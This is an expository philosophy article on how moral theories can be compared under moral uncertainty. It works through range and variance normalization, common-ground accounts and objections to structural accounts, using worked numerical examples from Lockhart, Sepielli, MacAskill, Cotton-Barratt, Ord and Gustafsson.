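# Structural accounts of intertheoretic value comparison under moral uncertainty

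## The problem of a common unit and the first proposals, 2000 to 2013

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what matters morally rather than about ordinary facts. A person can know exactly what twenty pounds would do for a distant stranger and still not know how strong her duty to help strangers is. Many philosophers who work on the subject think she should choose by considering both how likely each moral theory is to be true and how much is at stake if it is. To do that she needs intertheoretic comparisons, which are claims about how a difference between two options on one moral theory compares in size with a difference on another.

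A structural account of intertheoretic value comparisons derives a common unit solely from the pattern of scores that each theory assigns to the options. For example, it might rescale the scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every theory, whichever options those are. The philosopher Ted Lockhart published the first rule of this kind for moral theories in 2000. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord rejected structural accounts of how theories really compare, but still recommended a structural rule for making decisions when theories cannot be compared.

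### Weighing one theory against another

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) describes a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and three patients with the same condition. Greg is human, and Harold and Harry are chimpanzees. The whole vial would cure Greg completely or cure both chimpanzees. If Susan splits it, Greg recovers to 99% of full health and the chimpanzees to 50% each. Susan knows all of this, but she is unsure whether chimpanzee welfare has the same moral value as human welfare or none, and she thinks the two views equally likely.

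| Option | Chimpanzee welfare has no value | Chimpanzee welfare counts like human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Give Greg the whole vial | 100 | 100 |
| Split the vial | 99 | 199 |
| Give the chimpanzees the whole vial | 0 | 200 |

The thesis gives 0 rather than 100 as the value of the first option on the second view. This looks like a slip, since Greg's cure is worth 100 on either view. The best choice is the same with either figure.

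The numbers in the table measure choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given moral theory. A choiceworthiness function is the list of such numbers for one theory. Susan's credence in a view is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1, and she has a credence of 0.5 in each view. Most writers in this debate start from the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). An option's expected choiceworthiness is found by multiplying its choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory and adding up the results, and the rule is to choose the option with the highest sum. Splitting the vial has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 199 = 149, and the other two options have 100 each. MEC therefore favours the split, although Susan is certain that it is not the best option on either view. MacAskill thinks this is the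 right result, because each of the other two options risks a serious wrong.

### The arbitrary unit

The calculation works only if a point in the first column is worth as much as a point in the second, and it is not obvious what could make that true.

Scores of this sort usually lie on an interval scale, where ratios of differences have meaning but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, we can say that the air warmed twice as much on Tuesday as on Monday, but the size of a degree is a convention. A moral theory can have an interval scale if it ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes. If getting B for sure is exactly as choiceworthy, on some theory, as a fifty-fifty chance of A or C, then B lies halfway between A and C on that theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that any ranking of gambles that is complete and transitive, and satisfies conditions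 called continuity and independence, can be represented on an interval scale. If a function CW represents the theory, then so does k × CW + c, for any number c and any positive number k.

The constant c doesn't affect the decision, because it raises every option by the same amount, but the multiplier k can change it. Suppose that Susan multiplies the second column of her table by k, which leaves the second view unchanged. If we drop the common factor of one half, the three options now score 100 + 100k, 99 + 199k and 200k. The split wins if k is between 1/99 and 99. Greg gets the whole vial if k is below that range, and the chimpanzees get it if k is above. Each of the three options is therefore best for some permissible choice of unit.

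Susan does have a natural reason to set k at 1, since Greg appears on both views and neither gives her reason to think he matters more on one than on the other. The comparison is harder for other pairs of theories. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of a choice that would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. An average utilitarian, who judges outcomes by mean wellbeing, thinks it wrong to go ahead, while a total utilitarian, who judges by the sum, thinks it wrong not to. Although the two theories have nearly everything in common, there is no evident answer to whether the first wrong is bigger than the second.

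The general form of this worry is the arbitrary-unit argument, which MacAskill and colleagues attribute to a 2015 paper by the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen. According to the argument, choiceworthiness on a theory consists only in how the theory ranks options and gambles over options. That ranking fixes the numbers only up to the choice of k and c. It is therefore meaningless to call one unit on one theory larger than, smaller than or equal to one unit on another, and without such comparisons nobody can calculate an expectation across theories. The argument depends on its first premise, that a moral theory contains nothing relevant beyond its ranking, and MacAskill and colleagues eventually deny this premise. Structural accounts are attractive because they can accept it and still produce a common unit.

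Well before Nissan-Rozen set out this version of the case, James Hudson in 1989 and Edward Gracely in 1996 argued for the sceptical conclusion that values on different ethical theories cannot be compared. Someone who agrees with them can still act, for example by following whichever theory she finds most probable, an approach known as My Favourite Theory. But this approach ignores the stakes. Gustafsson, who once defended it, argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that over a sequence of choices it can also lead someone to do worse in expected moral value on every theory in which she has any credence.

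### Lockhart's principle of equity

In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), Lockhart proposed the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In any decision, the best available option under each theory is treated as equally right across theories, and the worst as equally wrong, except that if all the options are equally right under some theory, they all count as maximally right under it. Later writers call this procedure range normalization because it gives every theory the same range between its best and worst options.

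An example from MacAskill and colleagues has three options and two theories, T1 and T2, each with a credence of 0.5. The rescaled scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Option | T1 | T2 | T1 rescaled | T2 rescaled | Expected choiceworthiness after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

On the original numbers, C has the highest expected score, at 50, compared with 49.5 for B and 5 for A. But these scores depend on the arbitrary units in which each theory was written down. After rescaling, B clearly has the highest expected score, because it is nearly the best option on both theories, while A and C are each the worst on one of them.

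The example also shows why using only rankings would be a mistake. The Borda Rule, a voting method, scores an option by how many others it beats and how many beat it. Here it produces a three-way tie, because B is in the middle on both theories and A and C each come first once and last once. Unlike Lockhart's rule, it ignores the fact that B is only just behind the leader on each theory.

Lockhart knew that the rule might look invented to rescue moral hedging, and he defended it as "a principle of fair competition among moral theories", comparable to the democratic practice of counting every vote equally however strongly the voters feel. The underlying idea, which MacAskill and colleagues call equal say, is that theories held with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. The closest real voting system is range voting, in which each voter scores every candidate between fixed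 limits, say 0 and 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

### Matching theories where they agree

Lockhart's rule applies regardless of what the options are. Jacob Ross (2006) and Andrew Sepielli (2009) instead suggested finding a pair of options whose difference in value is the same on both theories and using that difference as the shared unit. This is a common-ground account, meaning one that bases a common unit on something two theories share.

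Sepielli's illustration shows why the idea is appealing. A shopper is sure that (A) harmlessly raising the wages of unskilled workers is better than (B) buying an alternative to factory-farmed meat, that B is better than (C) paying for the cruel treatment of human beings, and that the gap between A and B is much smaller than the gap between B and C. She is unsure where buying factory-farmed meat belongs in this ranking. On one theory it is morally equivalent to A, since it slightly raises the wages of farm workers, and on the other it is equivalent to C. Both theories share the background ranking, so it seems to supply a common unit. If the gap between B and C is twenty times the gap between A and B, she should buy the alternative if her credence in the second theory exceeds 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

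To apply this generally, Sepielli needed to define when two theories agree about the size of a difference. He proposed that the gap between A and B counts as the same size on both theories if its ratio to the gap between B and C is the same on both. Interval scales include information about ratios of differences, so the definition can be applied to theories with such scales, but it leads to contradictions.

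MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. In their example, Annie and Betty are both sixteen, and a drug would give each of them nine more years of life. The utilitarian counts years of life, while the prioritarian counts the square root of the years in each life, so that additional years add less and less. On both theories, saving Annie and Betty is exactly twice as choiceworthy, compared with doing nothing, as saving Annie alone. The ratios match, so by Sepielli's rule the value of one rescue should be the same on both theories. That value is 25 − 16 = 9 in utilitarian units and √25 − √16 = 1 in prioritarian units, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units.

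If Annie and Betty are instead sixty-four, again with nine years to gain, the two theories still agree on the two-to-one ratio, and the utilitarian value of a rescue is still 9. The prioritarian value is √73 − √64, or about 0.54. MacAskill and colleagues round this to 0.5 and conclude that one prioritarian unit equals about 18 utilitarian units; without the rounding, the figure is about 16.5. Both figures differ from the earlier exchange rate of 9, and the same calculation for newborns gives 3. The rule gives a different exchange rate between the same two theories for every age at which one applies it, and there is no evident reason to prefer one age to another.

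However, two theories can agree about a ratio without agreeing about the size of anything. A prioritarian might be a utilitarian with extra concern for the badly off, or one with reduced concern for the well off, and the square-root formula fits both descriptions equally well. Toby Ord and Brian Hedden each pressed this objection, and Sepielli withdrew the proposal in his 2010 doctoral dissertation. In a later essay, *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, he writes that the 2009 proposal "will not work". The objection applies only to agreement defined by ratios. It does not rule out other kinds of common ground, such as the shared categories of reasons that Christian Tarsney later proposed, or Susan's simple thought that Greg matters equally on both of her views.

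### Objections to Lockhart's rule

Sepielli was also Lockhart's most thorough critic. He presented his objections at a utilitarian studies conference in *Moral Uncertainty and the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories* (Sepielli 2008) and published them in a journal in 2013.

Two of them concern Lockhart's practice of rescaling separately for each decision. A choice between lying and telling the truth may be a small matter on utilitarianism and a grave one on Kantianism, the duty-based ethics that descends from Immanuel Kant. Lockhart's rule cannot reflect this difference, because it gives both theories the same distance from best to worst in every decision. It also generates inconsistent comparisons. In the table above, the gap between A and B after rescaling is 0.1 on T1 and 0.9 on T2. If option C is removed and the values are rescaled, A becomes the best option on T1 and the worst on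 T2, B becomes the worst on T1 and the best on T2, and the gap is 1 on both theories. B used to beat A by 0.9 to 0.5, and now the two are tied, although nothing about A, B or either theory has changed. Rescaling once across all the decisions a person might face, a broad normalization rather than a narrow one, would remove both problems but would be less practical.

Rescaling across all decisions would worsen another problem Sepielli raises, which is that some theories have no best or worst option. On total utilitarianism, one can always improve a world by adding another happy person, so there is no maximum for Lockhart's rule to equalize.

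Sepielli himself thought that arbitrariness was "perhaps the most telling problem". He asked why one should equalize the values of the best and worst options across theories, rather than those of the best and average options. The economist Amartya Sen had made the same point about people rather than theories in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Economists who want to add up different people's preferences also face utility scales with arbitrary units. One solution is to assign 0 to each person's worst alternative and 1 to the best. Sen doubted that this was especially fair, since one could just as well assign 0 to the worst alternative and 1 to the sum of a person's utilities from all the alternatives. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that, when everyone faces the same number of options, Sen's alternative amounts to equalizing the gap between the average and the worst.

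These rules agree about the table above because the scores on T1 and T2 happen to have the same shape, but they disagree when the shapes differ. Suppose that T2 instead scored A, B and C at 0, 10 and 100, with T1 and the equal credences unchanged.

| What the rule equalizes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst option (Lockhart) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best and average option (Sepielli's example) | 1.36 | 1.31 | 0.79 |
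| Worst option and sum of scores (Sen's example) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Lockhart's rule ranks the three options equally, the second rule favours A, and the third favours C. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Each rule treats the two theories alike in some respect, so equal treatment is not by itself a sufficient reason to choose one rule over the others.

Sepielli also rejected the appeal to fairness in principle, on the grounds that moral theories, unlike voters, cannot be treated fairly or unfairly. He objected to any solution that imposes a unit from outside rather than finding it in the theories themselves. What a person ought to do would then depend partly on which method of rescaling she had picked, which he considers irrelevant.

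### What a normalization is for

How much these objections matter depends on what the rescaling is for, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three possible aims. A normalization might represent how theories really compare. It might instead override the true comparison in decision-making, on the grounds that a person should not let one theory determine everything she does, even if it really does put far more at stake than its rivals. Or it might provide a way to decide when there is no true comparison.

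All three positions have counterparts in comparisons between people. One could hold that everyone's best outcomes really are equally good for them, and their worst equally bad. One could instead accept that a "utility monster", a person with enormously strong preferences, has more to gain than other people, but refuse to let that person's wishes settle every social choice. Or one could deny that different people's preferences can be compared at all and treat equal ranges only as a fair basis for agreement, which is one way to understand range voting.

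Lockhart did not make clear which aim he had. MacAskill and colleagues note that he says the maximum degrees of rightness "should be considered equal", not that they are equal, and read him as offering a way to decide between incomparable theories. On that reading, several of Sepielli's objections lose their force. If there is no fact about whether a lie matters more on Kantianism than on utilitarianism, Lockhart's rule cannot misrepresent it. Units that change from one decision to the next do not contradict each other either, because they are not claims about how the theories compare. The appeal to fairness is also easier to defend, as a wish not to favour one theory over another without grounds. Against the first aim the objections stand, because if a theory puts little at stake in a decision, fairness is no reason to treat it as putting more at stake.

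The charge of arbitrariness applies under all three aims. Even someone who only wants a reasonable way to choose between incomparable theories needs a reason to equalize the range rather than some other feature of the scores. Lockhart asserted without argument that his rule was the best way to give theories an equal say. In 1995, the philosopher Daniel Hausman had defended a stronger claim about the equivalent rule for persons. He argued that the only way to compare the strength of different people's preferences is to give everyone's preferences the same range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject that claim because other features of the scores can also supply a common unit.

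## Variance normalization and the arguments for it, 2014 to 2020

From 2014 onwards, MacAskill argued for equalizing the variance of each theory's scores, drawing on proofs in an unpublished manuscript by Owen Cotton-Barratt. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord set out the full case in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, published in February 2020. They judge each method by how well it respects the principle of equal say.

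A poor choice of unit can defeat that principle even for two closely related theories. Suppose we match average and total utilitarianism on worlds with a single inhabitant, where average and total wellbeing are equal. In a world of billions, total utilitarianism will then determine nearly every decision about population size, even for someone who thinks average utilitarianism much more probable. If we match them on worlds of 10^100 people instead, average utilitarianism will determine nearly every decision.

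### Six ways to rescale a theory

The variance of a theory's scores is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Variance normalization rescales each option's score as follows:

normalized score of A = (CW(A) − mean score) ÷ standard deviation

Every theory's scores then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Statisticians call such rescaled values z-scores and use them to compare quantities that have no common unit. Only dividing by the standard deviation affects decisions, since subtracting the mean shifts every option equally. If a theory scores all options the same, its standard deviation is zero and the rule does not rescale it. This is harmless because such a theory cannot favour any option. MacAskill and colleagues use the name variance voting for the rule of applying MEC to the rescaled scores when theories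 cannot be compared.

The choice of method can change a decision. Suppose there are ten possible options, all with equal weight. T1 assigns 1 to five of them and 0 to the other five. T2 assigns 10 to one option, −10 to another, 1 to four and −1 to the remaining four. Someone with credence 0.15 in T1 and 0.85 in T2 must choose between X, which scores 1 on T1 and −1 on T2, and Y, which scores 0 on T1 and 1 on T2.

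The range is 1 on T1 and 20 on T2, so after range normalization X is better than Y by 1 on T1 and worse by 2/20, or 0.1, on T2. Weighted by credence, these differences are 0.15 in favour of X and 0.085 in favour of Y, so X wins. The standard deviations are 0.5 on T1 and about 4.56 on T2, so after variance normalization X is better by 2 on T1 and worse by about 0.44 on T2. The weighted differences are then 0.30 in favour of X and about 0.37 in favour of Y, so Y wins.

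| Method | What it makes equal across theories | Credence in T1 above which X wins |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Gap between the best and worst options | 0.09 |
| Max-mean | Gap between the best option and the mean | 0.09 |
| Mean-min | Gap between the mean and the worst option | 0.09 |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | 0.18 |
| Mean absolute difference | Average gap between two options | 0.19 |
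| Mean absolute deviation from the median | Average distance from the median option | 0.26 |

The first three methods are the ones Lockhart, Sepielli and Sen had mentioned, and they agree here only because both theories are symmetrical. All three take T2's unit from its two extreme options, which makes the differences among the other eight look trivial.

Max-mean and mean-min are clearly biased when theories aren't symmetrical. Suppose nine of ten options score 0 on two theories, while the tenth scores −10 on the first and 10 on the second. The theories are mirror images, so giving them equal say should make the disaster on the first as large as the windfall on the second. Max-mean makes the disaster nine times as large, because it equalizes the gap between the best option and the mean, which is 1 on the first theory and 9 on the second. Mean-min has the opposite bias. The other four methods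 treat the two theories alike.

### Sophie and the murderer at the door

MacAskill and colleagues argue against range normalization with the case of Sophie, who has a 1% credence in an absolutist theory and a 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism with limits. On the absolutist theory, options are simply permissible or wrong, and lying is wrong. On the utilitarian theory, nothing is better than saving ten billion lives and nothing is worse than forcing ten billion people to live in agony. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying.

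Range normalization makes the gap between lying and not lying on the absolutist theory as large as the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes on the utilitarian one. If we count a life saved and a life of agony as one unit each, saving a family of four is worth 4 parts in 20 billion of that gap. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

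The example depends on rescaling across all possible options. If Sophie rescales only across the two options at the door, as Lockhart proposed, the gap between them is 1 on both theories, and lying has an expected value of 0.99, compared with 0.01 for the other option.

Variance normalization reduces the influence of absolutism, but perhaps not enough. Suppose half of all options are wrong on the absolutist theory, the proportion that gives the theory least weight. The gap between lying and not lying is then two standard deviations. With four lives at stake, Sophie may lie only if the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores is below about 198 lives, since 0.99 × 4/198 equals 0.01 × 2. For that to hold, even if all other options scored close to zero, outcomes at the ten-billion limits would have to make up less than about four in ten quadrillion of the total. Variance squares deviations,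 so extreme scores get a great deal of weight. Median deviation doesn't square them, so Sophie could lie even if such outcomes made up as much as two in a hundred million.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that examples cannot settle the choice between variance, median deviation and mean absolute difference, and they turn to two formal accounts of equal say.

### Equal distance from an indifferent theory

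A theory on which all options are equally choiceworthy has no influence on any decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such a theory's scores uniform and propose to measure any theory's influence by how far its scores are from the nearest uniform scores.

With two options, we can plot a theory as a point, with its score for A on the horizontal axis and its score for B on the vertical axis. The uniform theories form the diagonal line where the coordinates are equal. For a theory at (−4, 1), the nearest point on the diagonal is (−1.5, −1.5), where both coordinates equal the theory's mean score. The straight-line distance between the two points is the square root of 2.5² + 2.5², or about 3.54.

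The same construction works for any finite number of options, n, in a space of n dimensions. The distance to the nearest uniform theory is the square root of the summed squared deviations from the mean. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this distance the standard deviation, but the usual definition divides the sum by n before taking the root, so the distance is √n times the standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation is 2.5 and the distance is √2 × 2.5, or about 3.54. Because n is the same for every theory, the extra factor doesn't affect the argument, and equal distances still require equal variances.

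However, this result depends on using Euclidean (straight-line) distance. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate, the nearest uniform theory is at the median score, and equal distances require equal median deviation. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, the nearest uniform theory is halfway between the best and worst scores, and equal distances require equal ranges. These measures belong to an infinite family in which only Euclidean distance treats all directions in the space alike, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that it is "not obviously correct" for this purpose. The argument rules out max-mean and mean-min, but not range normalization, which Sophie's case was supposed to discredit. The book presents only the Euclidean version.

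### Equal voting power

In voting theory, a voter's power is the probability that her vote decides an election, assuming that all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply this idea to moral theories by starting from ignorance about how a person's credence is distributed and asking what difference a tiny extra credence in one theory would make.

Let M be the options' average scores, weighted by her existing credences, and let CW be their scores on the theory in question. Shifting a small credence p to that theory changes the overall scores to (1 − p)M + p × CW. If the theory ranks A above B, the shift moves A ahead of B only if B was leading by less than p/(1 − p) times the gap CW(A) − CW(B). When p is tiny, the probability of a lead that small is proportional to the gap. Summing these probabilities over all pairs of options gives a total proportional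 to the mean absolute difference in the theory's scores. If equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, then normalization should equalize the mean absolute difference across theories.

But some changes matter more than others. On utilitarianism, a million deaths matter far more than a pinprick. Multiplying the chance of changing the decision by the size of the gain, which is also CW(A) − CW(B), gives a squared gap for each pair of options. The average squared gap between two options drawn at random is twice the variance, so theories have equal expected gains only if they have equal variances. Gains on different theories are comparable only if the theories already have a common unit. The proof therefore requires that the same normalization be used to measure gains and to make decisions.

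The proof represents ignorance by a probability distribution over the decisions a person might face and another over the normalized theories she might believe. It makes three assumptions about them:

- Swapping the labels of the options changes no probabilities.
- Almost every combination of scores has some positive probability density.
- The probability that an option is available does not depend on which other options are available.

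Technical conditions also keep the quantities smooth and finite. The assumption about availability does not hold for ordinary decisions, since anyone who can flick a switch can also leave it alone. It is an idealization, like the assumption in voting theory that voters choose independently and at random.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that variance normalization is the best method because it is the only one that both arguments can support. The voting-power argument seems stronger, since it is easier to explain why the size of a gain should count than why moral theories should obey Euclidean geometry. MacAskill and colleagues also find the voting-power argument more compelling.

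### Why options need weights

The variance, unlike the range, depends on how many options have a given score, so describing the options more finely can change it. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with four options and two theories.

| Option | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Both theories have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54. Suppose the agent notices two ways of doing D that do not differ morally. If we count them as separate options, the variance rises to 59.2 on T1 and 66.2 on T2, and T2 loses influence when the scores are rescaled. As a result, someone with a credence of 0.39 in T1 should choose D before the split but A after it.

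The solution is a measure, which assigns each option a size, and the sizes add up to 1. If D has a size of one quarter, its two versions can have one eighth each, which keeps the weighted variance at 54 on both theories. A measure also makes it possible to normalize many theories with no best or worst option. Total utilitarianism, for example, can have a finite variance if extreme outcomes have small enough weights.

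It is less clear where the measure should come from. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the agent's current credences about her options, because these change whenever she makes a decision or learns something, and the comparison between theories would change with them. They propose her fundamental prior, the credences she starts from before taking any evidence into account. Gustafsson replies that past priors are irrelevant to what a conscientious person should do now. He also agrees with Marcus Pivato, who complained in a 2022 review of the book that its measure lacked any justification.

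Gustafsson adds that weights don't solve a related problem. Splitting an option leaves its total weight unchanged, but a genuinely new option with the same scores as an old one adds weight. If we normalize only across the available options, the added weight can change the variance and, with it, the decision.

### All possible decisions or only this one

The article and the book appeared in the same year and share two authors, but they differ on which options to include. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad normalization, which they define as equalizing each theory's expected variance across all the sets of options the agent might face, weighted by her prior. This method lets the stakes of a decision differ between theories and prevents cycles.

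They show that every narrow method produces cycles in some cases. When only two options are available, a narrow method makes the gap between them the same size on every theory, so the option favored by theories with more total credence wins. The example below has three theories, R, S and T.

| Option | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
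| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

Between A and B, B wins because R and T, which favor it, have a combined credence of 0.7. Between B and C, C wins because R and S have a combined credence of 0.7. But between C and A, A wins because S and T have a combined credence of 0.6. So the agent should choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

Broad normalization over the same three options avoids this. The scores on each theory are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so no rescaling is necessary. The expected scores rank C first, B second and A third. C now beats A because the gap between them is 2 on R and only 1 on each of S and T.

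MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow normalization, mainly because people can use it. Hardly anyone could say where an option falls in the distribution of all conceivable options, but people know at least roughly what their options are in a particular decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that they are looking for a criterion of the right choice, which need not be a practical guide. MacAskill and colleagues also argue that narrow normalization helps with theories on which some options cannot be ranked at all. Without it, a small credence in such a theory could leave the agent with no overall ranking.

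In the book, MacAskill and colleagues admit that narrow rules violate Contraction Consistency, the principle that removing options that were not among the best should not change which options are best. The usual argument for this principle is that anyone who violates it could be led through a series of trades to something strictly worse than she started with. MacAskill and colleagues doubt this argument, citing Arif Ahmed's view that agents with cyclical preferences can avoid such exploitation. Gustafsson thinks Ahmed's defence fails if the agent can reason backwards, even minimally, from her later choices. Another argument for the principle is that voting rules that violate it encourage tactical voting, but this is irrelevant here because theories cannot misreport their rankings.

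The voting-power proof fits broad normalization better because it gives each theory a single multiplier that applies across all decisions. The proof applies to narrow normalization only if we treat each decision as the only one that could arise.

### Plans that are worse on every theory

Gustafsson's main objection uses a case in which no one else exploits the agent. Suppose that someone has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, T1 and T2, and a forthcoming paper will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. If the paper supports T1, she will choose between going up, worth 5 on T1 and 1 on T2, and going down, worth 4 on both. If it supports T2, going up will instead be worth 1 on T1 and 5 on T2, and going down will still be worth 4 on both.

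With two options, narrow variance normalization follows the more probable theory, so she will go up whichever theory the paper supports. If T1 is true, the paper has a 0.6 probability of supporting it, so always going up has an expected value on T1 of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, whereas always going down has an expected value of 4. The figures for T2 are the same. Her plan is therefore worse in expectation whichever theory is true, and she can work this out in advance without comparing the theories. The news determines which choice she faces, which may seem odd, but Gustafsson gets the same result in a longer example without this feature.

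The objection also applies to narrow range normalization and the Borda Rule. It does not apply to broad normalization with a fixed measure, because a fixed measure keeps the exchange rate between the theories constant. Suppose one unit on T2 is worth k units on T1. Going up after news that supports T1 is best only if k is below 1/2, and going up after news that supports T2 is best only if k is above 2, so no constant rate makes both best. If the measure instead changes with the agent's current credences about what will be available, the exchange rate can change too, and the problem returns.

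Gustafsson also considers normalizing once, across all the plans available at the start, and then keeping to the chosen plan. This avoids the worse plan, but it makes the right choice depend on options that are no longer open, and it requires the agent to ignore new moral evidence.

This objection therefore applies to the book's preferred version of variance voting but not to the article's. But any constant exchange rate, even one picked at random, would also avoid it, so the objection does not favor variance over other broad methods.

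## The case against structural accounts and the rival views, 2018 onwards

Variance voting is a rule for choosing between incomparable theories. It is a separate question whether equal variance, or any other structural feature, shows how theories really compare. MacAskill and colleagues argue that no structural feature does, though they have often heard people defend the idea in conversation.

The main attraction of structural accounts is their generality. Kantianism and utilitarianism have little in common, yet some comparisons between them seem obvious. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018), Tarsney imagines someone who could push an innocent person in front of a trolley, killing her but saving a second innocent person and preventing $1,000 of damage to a third person's car. The killing seems more wrong according to Kantianism than protecting the car is good according to utilitarianism.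 A structural account could explain how such a comparison is possible, because it requires only that the theories have interval scales. For the same reason, it can answer the arbitrary-unit argument, which assumes that a theory is only a ranking of gambles. It also guards against swamping, in which a theory that a person thinks very unlikely determines their decisions because far more is at stake if it is true.

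Structural accounts don't readily apply to every moral theory. Tarsney points out in *Vive la Différence?* (2021) that many moral theories have no interval scale. An extreme libertarian view, for example, might only divide options into permissible and impermissible. Such a theory has no range or variance to equalize unless someone adds numbers to it.

Most of the theories in the book's five objections do have interval scales. Each objection describes a person who compares theories in a way that seems sensible but that every structural account rules out.

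### Humans only, or all sentient creatures

MacAskill and colleagues compare two forms of utilitarianism across three possible worlds. The views differ only over whose welfare counts. On the first, only humans count, while on the second all sentient creatures do, with an animal life worth half as much as a human life.

| World | Humans-only view | All-sentient-creatures view | All-sentient-creatures view after range normalization |
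|---|---|---|---|
| No humans or animals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans, no animals | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

It is natural to give human lives the same value on both views, as in the second and third columns. Range normalization instead makes 100 humans worth 100 points on the humans-only view and 20 on the one that also counts animals, so a human life is worth five times as much if animals don't count. After variance normalization the ratio is about 4.6, because the views' standard deviations are about 47 and 216.

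This can change what a person should do. Suppose she can save either 100 humans or 400 animals. If human lives have the same value on both views, she should save the animals once her credence in the all-sentient-creatures view exceeds 50%. The threshold rises to 83% if she takes her exchange rate from the range of the three worlds, and to 82% if she takes it from the variance.

The exchange rate also depends on how many animals the third world contains. With 8,000 animals instead of 800, its score on the all-sentient-creatures view would be 4,100. Range normalization would then make a human life worth 41 times as much on the humans-only view as on the all-sentient-creatures view, even though neither view's account of human value has changed.

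### Amplified theories

Two theories can also rank all options and gambles identically and still seem to differ in how much is at stake. Suppose a woman thinks her relationships with her family and friends make their welfare ten times as valuable as a stranger's. She then becomes convinced that everyone's welfare counts equally. MacAskill and colleagues describe two views she might now hold. On Benthamite utilitarianism, relationships add no value, so her family and friends matter only as much as she used to think strangers did. On kinship utilitarianism, she has a morally important relationship with every human being, so strangers matter as much as she used to think her family and friends did.

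On both views she should maximize the sum of human welfare. But with the weights above, every difference between options is ten times as large on kinship utilitarianism, which makes it an amplified version of Benthamite utilitarianism. Every structural method treats the two views as having equal stakes, because normalization removes the multiplier.

The multiplier can change what she should do. Suppose she has a credence of 0.2 in utilitarianism and 0.8 in a non-consequentialist theory on which breaking a certain promise is 5 units worse than keeping it. Breaking it would benefit strangers by 3 units on Benthamite utilitarianism and 30 on kinship utilitarianism. If her utilitarianism is Benthamite, the expected gain from breaking the promise is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is less than the expected wrong of 0.8 × 5 = 4, so she should keep it. If it is the kinship version, the expected gain is 0.2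 × 30 = 6, so she should break it.

A structuralist will object that this calculation assumes the common scale it is supposed to support. But MacAskill and colleagues also describe differences that don't depend on such a calculation. On Benthamite utilitarianism, killing someone is wrong because it reduces total welfare, while on kinship utilitarianism it also violates a special relationship. Disappointment would be a fitting response to becoming a Benthamite, since the woman's family would matter less than she had thought, whereas wonder at her connection with strangers might be fitting if she adopted the kinship view. The evidence for the two views can differ too. Benthamite utilitarianism is more plausible if she changed her mind because equal weights are simpler, and kinship utilitarianism is more plausible if she did so because it is arbitrary whom she happens to be close to.

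MacAskill and colleagues conclude that a moral theory includes both a ranking and an explanation of that ranking, so they reject the first premise of the arbitrary-unit argument.

Their formal argument is that someone may reasonably believe in two theories, one of which amplifies the other, so structural accounts must be false. They call this inference uncontroversial, but someone might reasonably believe a false comparison, just as a mathematician can reasonably believe a false conjecture. The inference is valid if a structural account is a claim about what rational people must believe. If it is only a claim about which comparisons are true, the example is evidence against it but does not prove it false.

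### Meursault, Abel and Beth

Meursault gives up his values one at a time, first art, then other people's interests and finally his own happiness, until he thinks nothing matters. It seems natural for him to see this as a gradual loss of value. On a structural account, the stakes stay constant until the last step, so his remaining values must become more important each time he gives one up.

Suppose Abel is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both have value, but is certain how to weigh them if both do. On the theory that values both, the achievement in one option is worth 200 and the pleasure in another is worth 100. He uses the same ratio to compare the achievement-only theory with the pleasure-only theory. Structural accounts rule this out because the scores on those two theories have the same shape, so the accounts must give them the same range and variance.

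Beth is also unsure whether it is pleasure or achievement that has value, but she is certain that the two would be incomparable if both did. She therefore thinks that the pleasure-only and achievement-only theories are incomparable. Her view seems reasonable, but a structural account compares any two theories that have interval scales.

### How a structuralist might reply

A structuralist could reject the intuitions behind these cases and accept, for example, that human lives have less value if animals also count, odd as that seems. But such intuitions are a large part of the reason for thinking that theories can be compared at all, so a structuralist who rejects them has a much weaker reply to sceptics about comparison.

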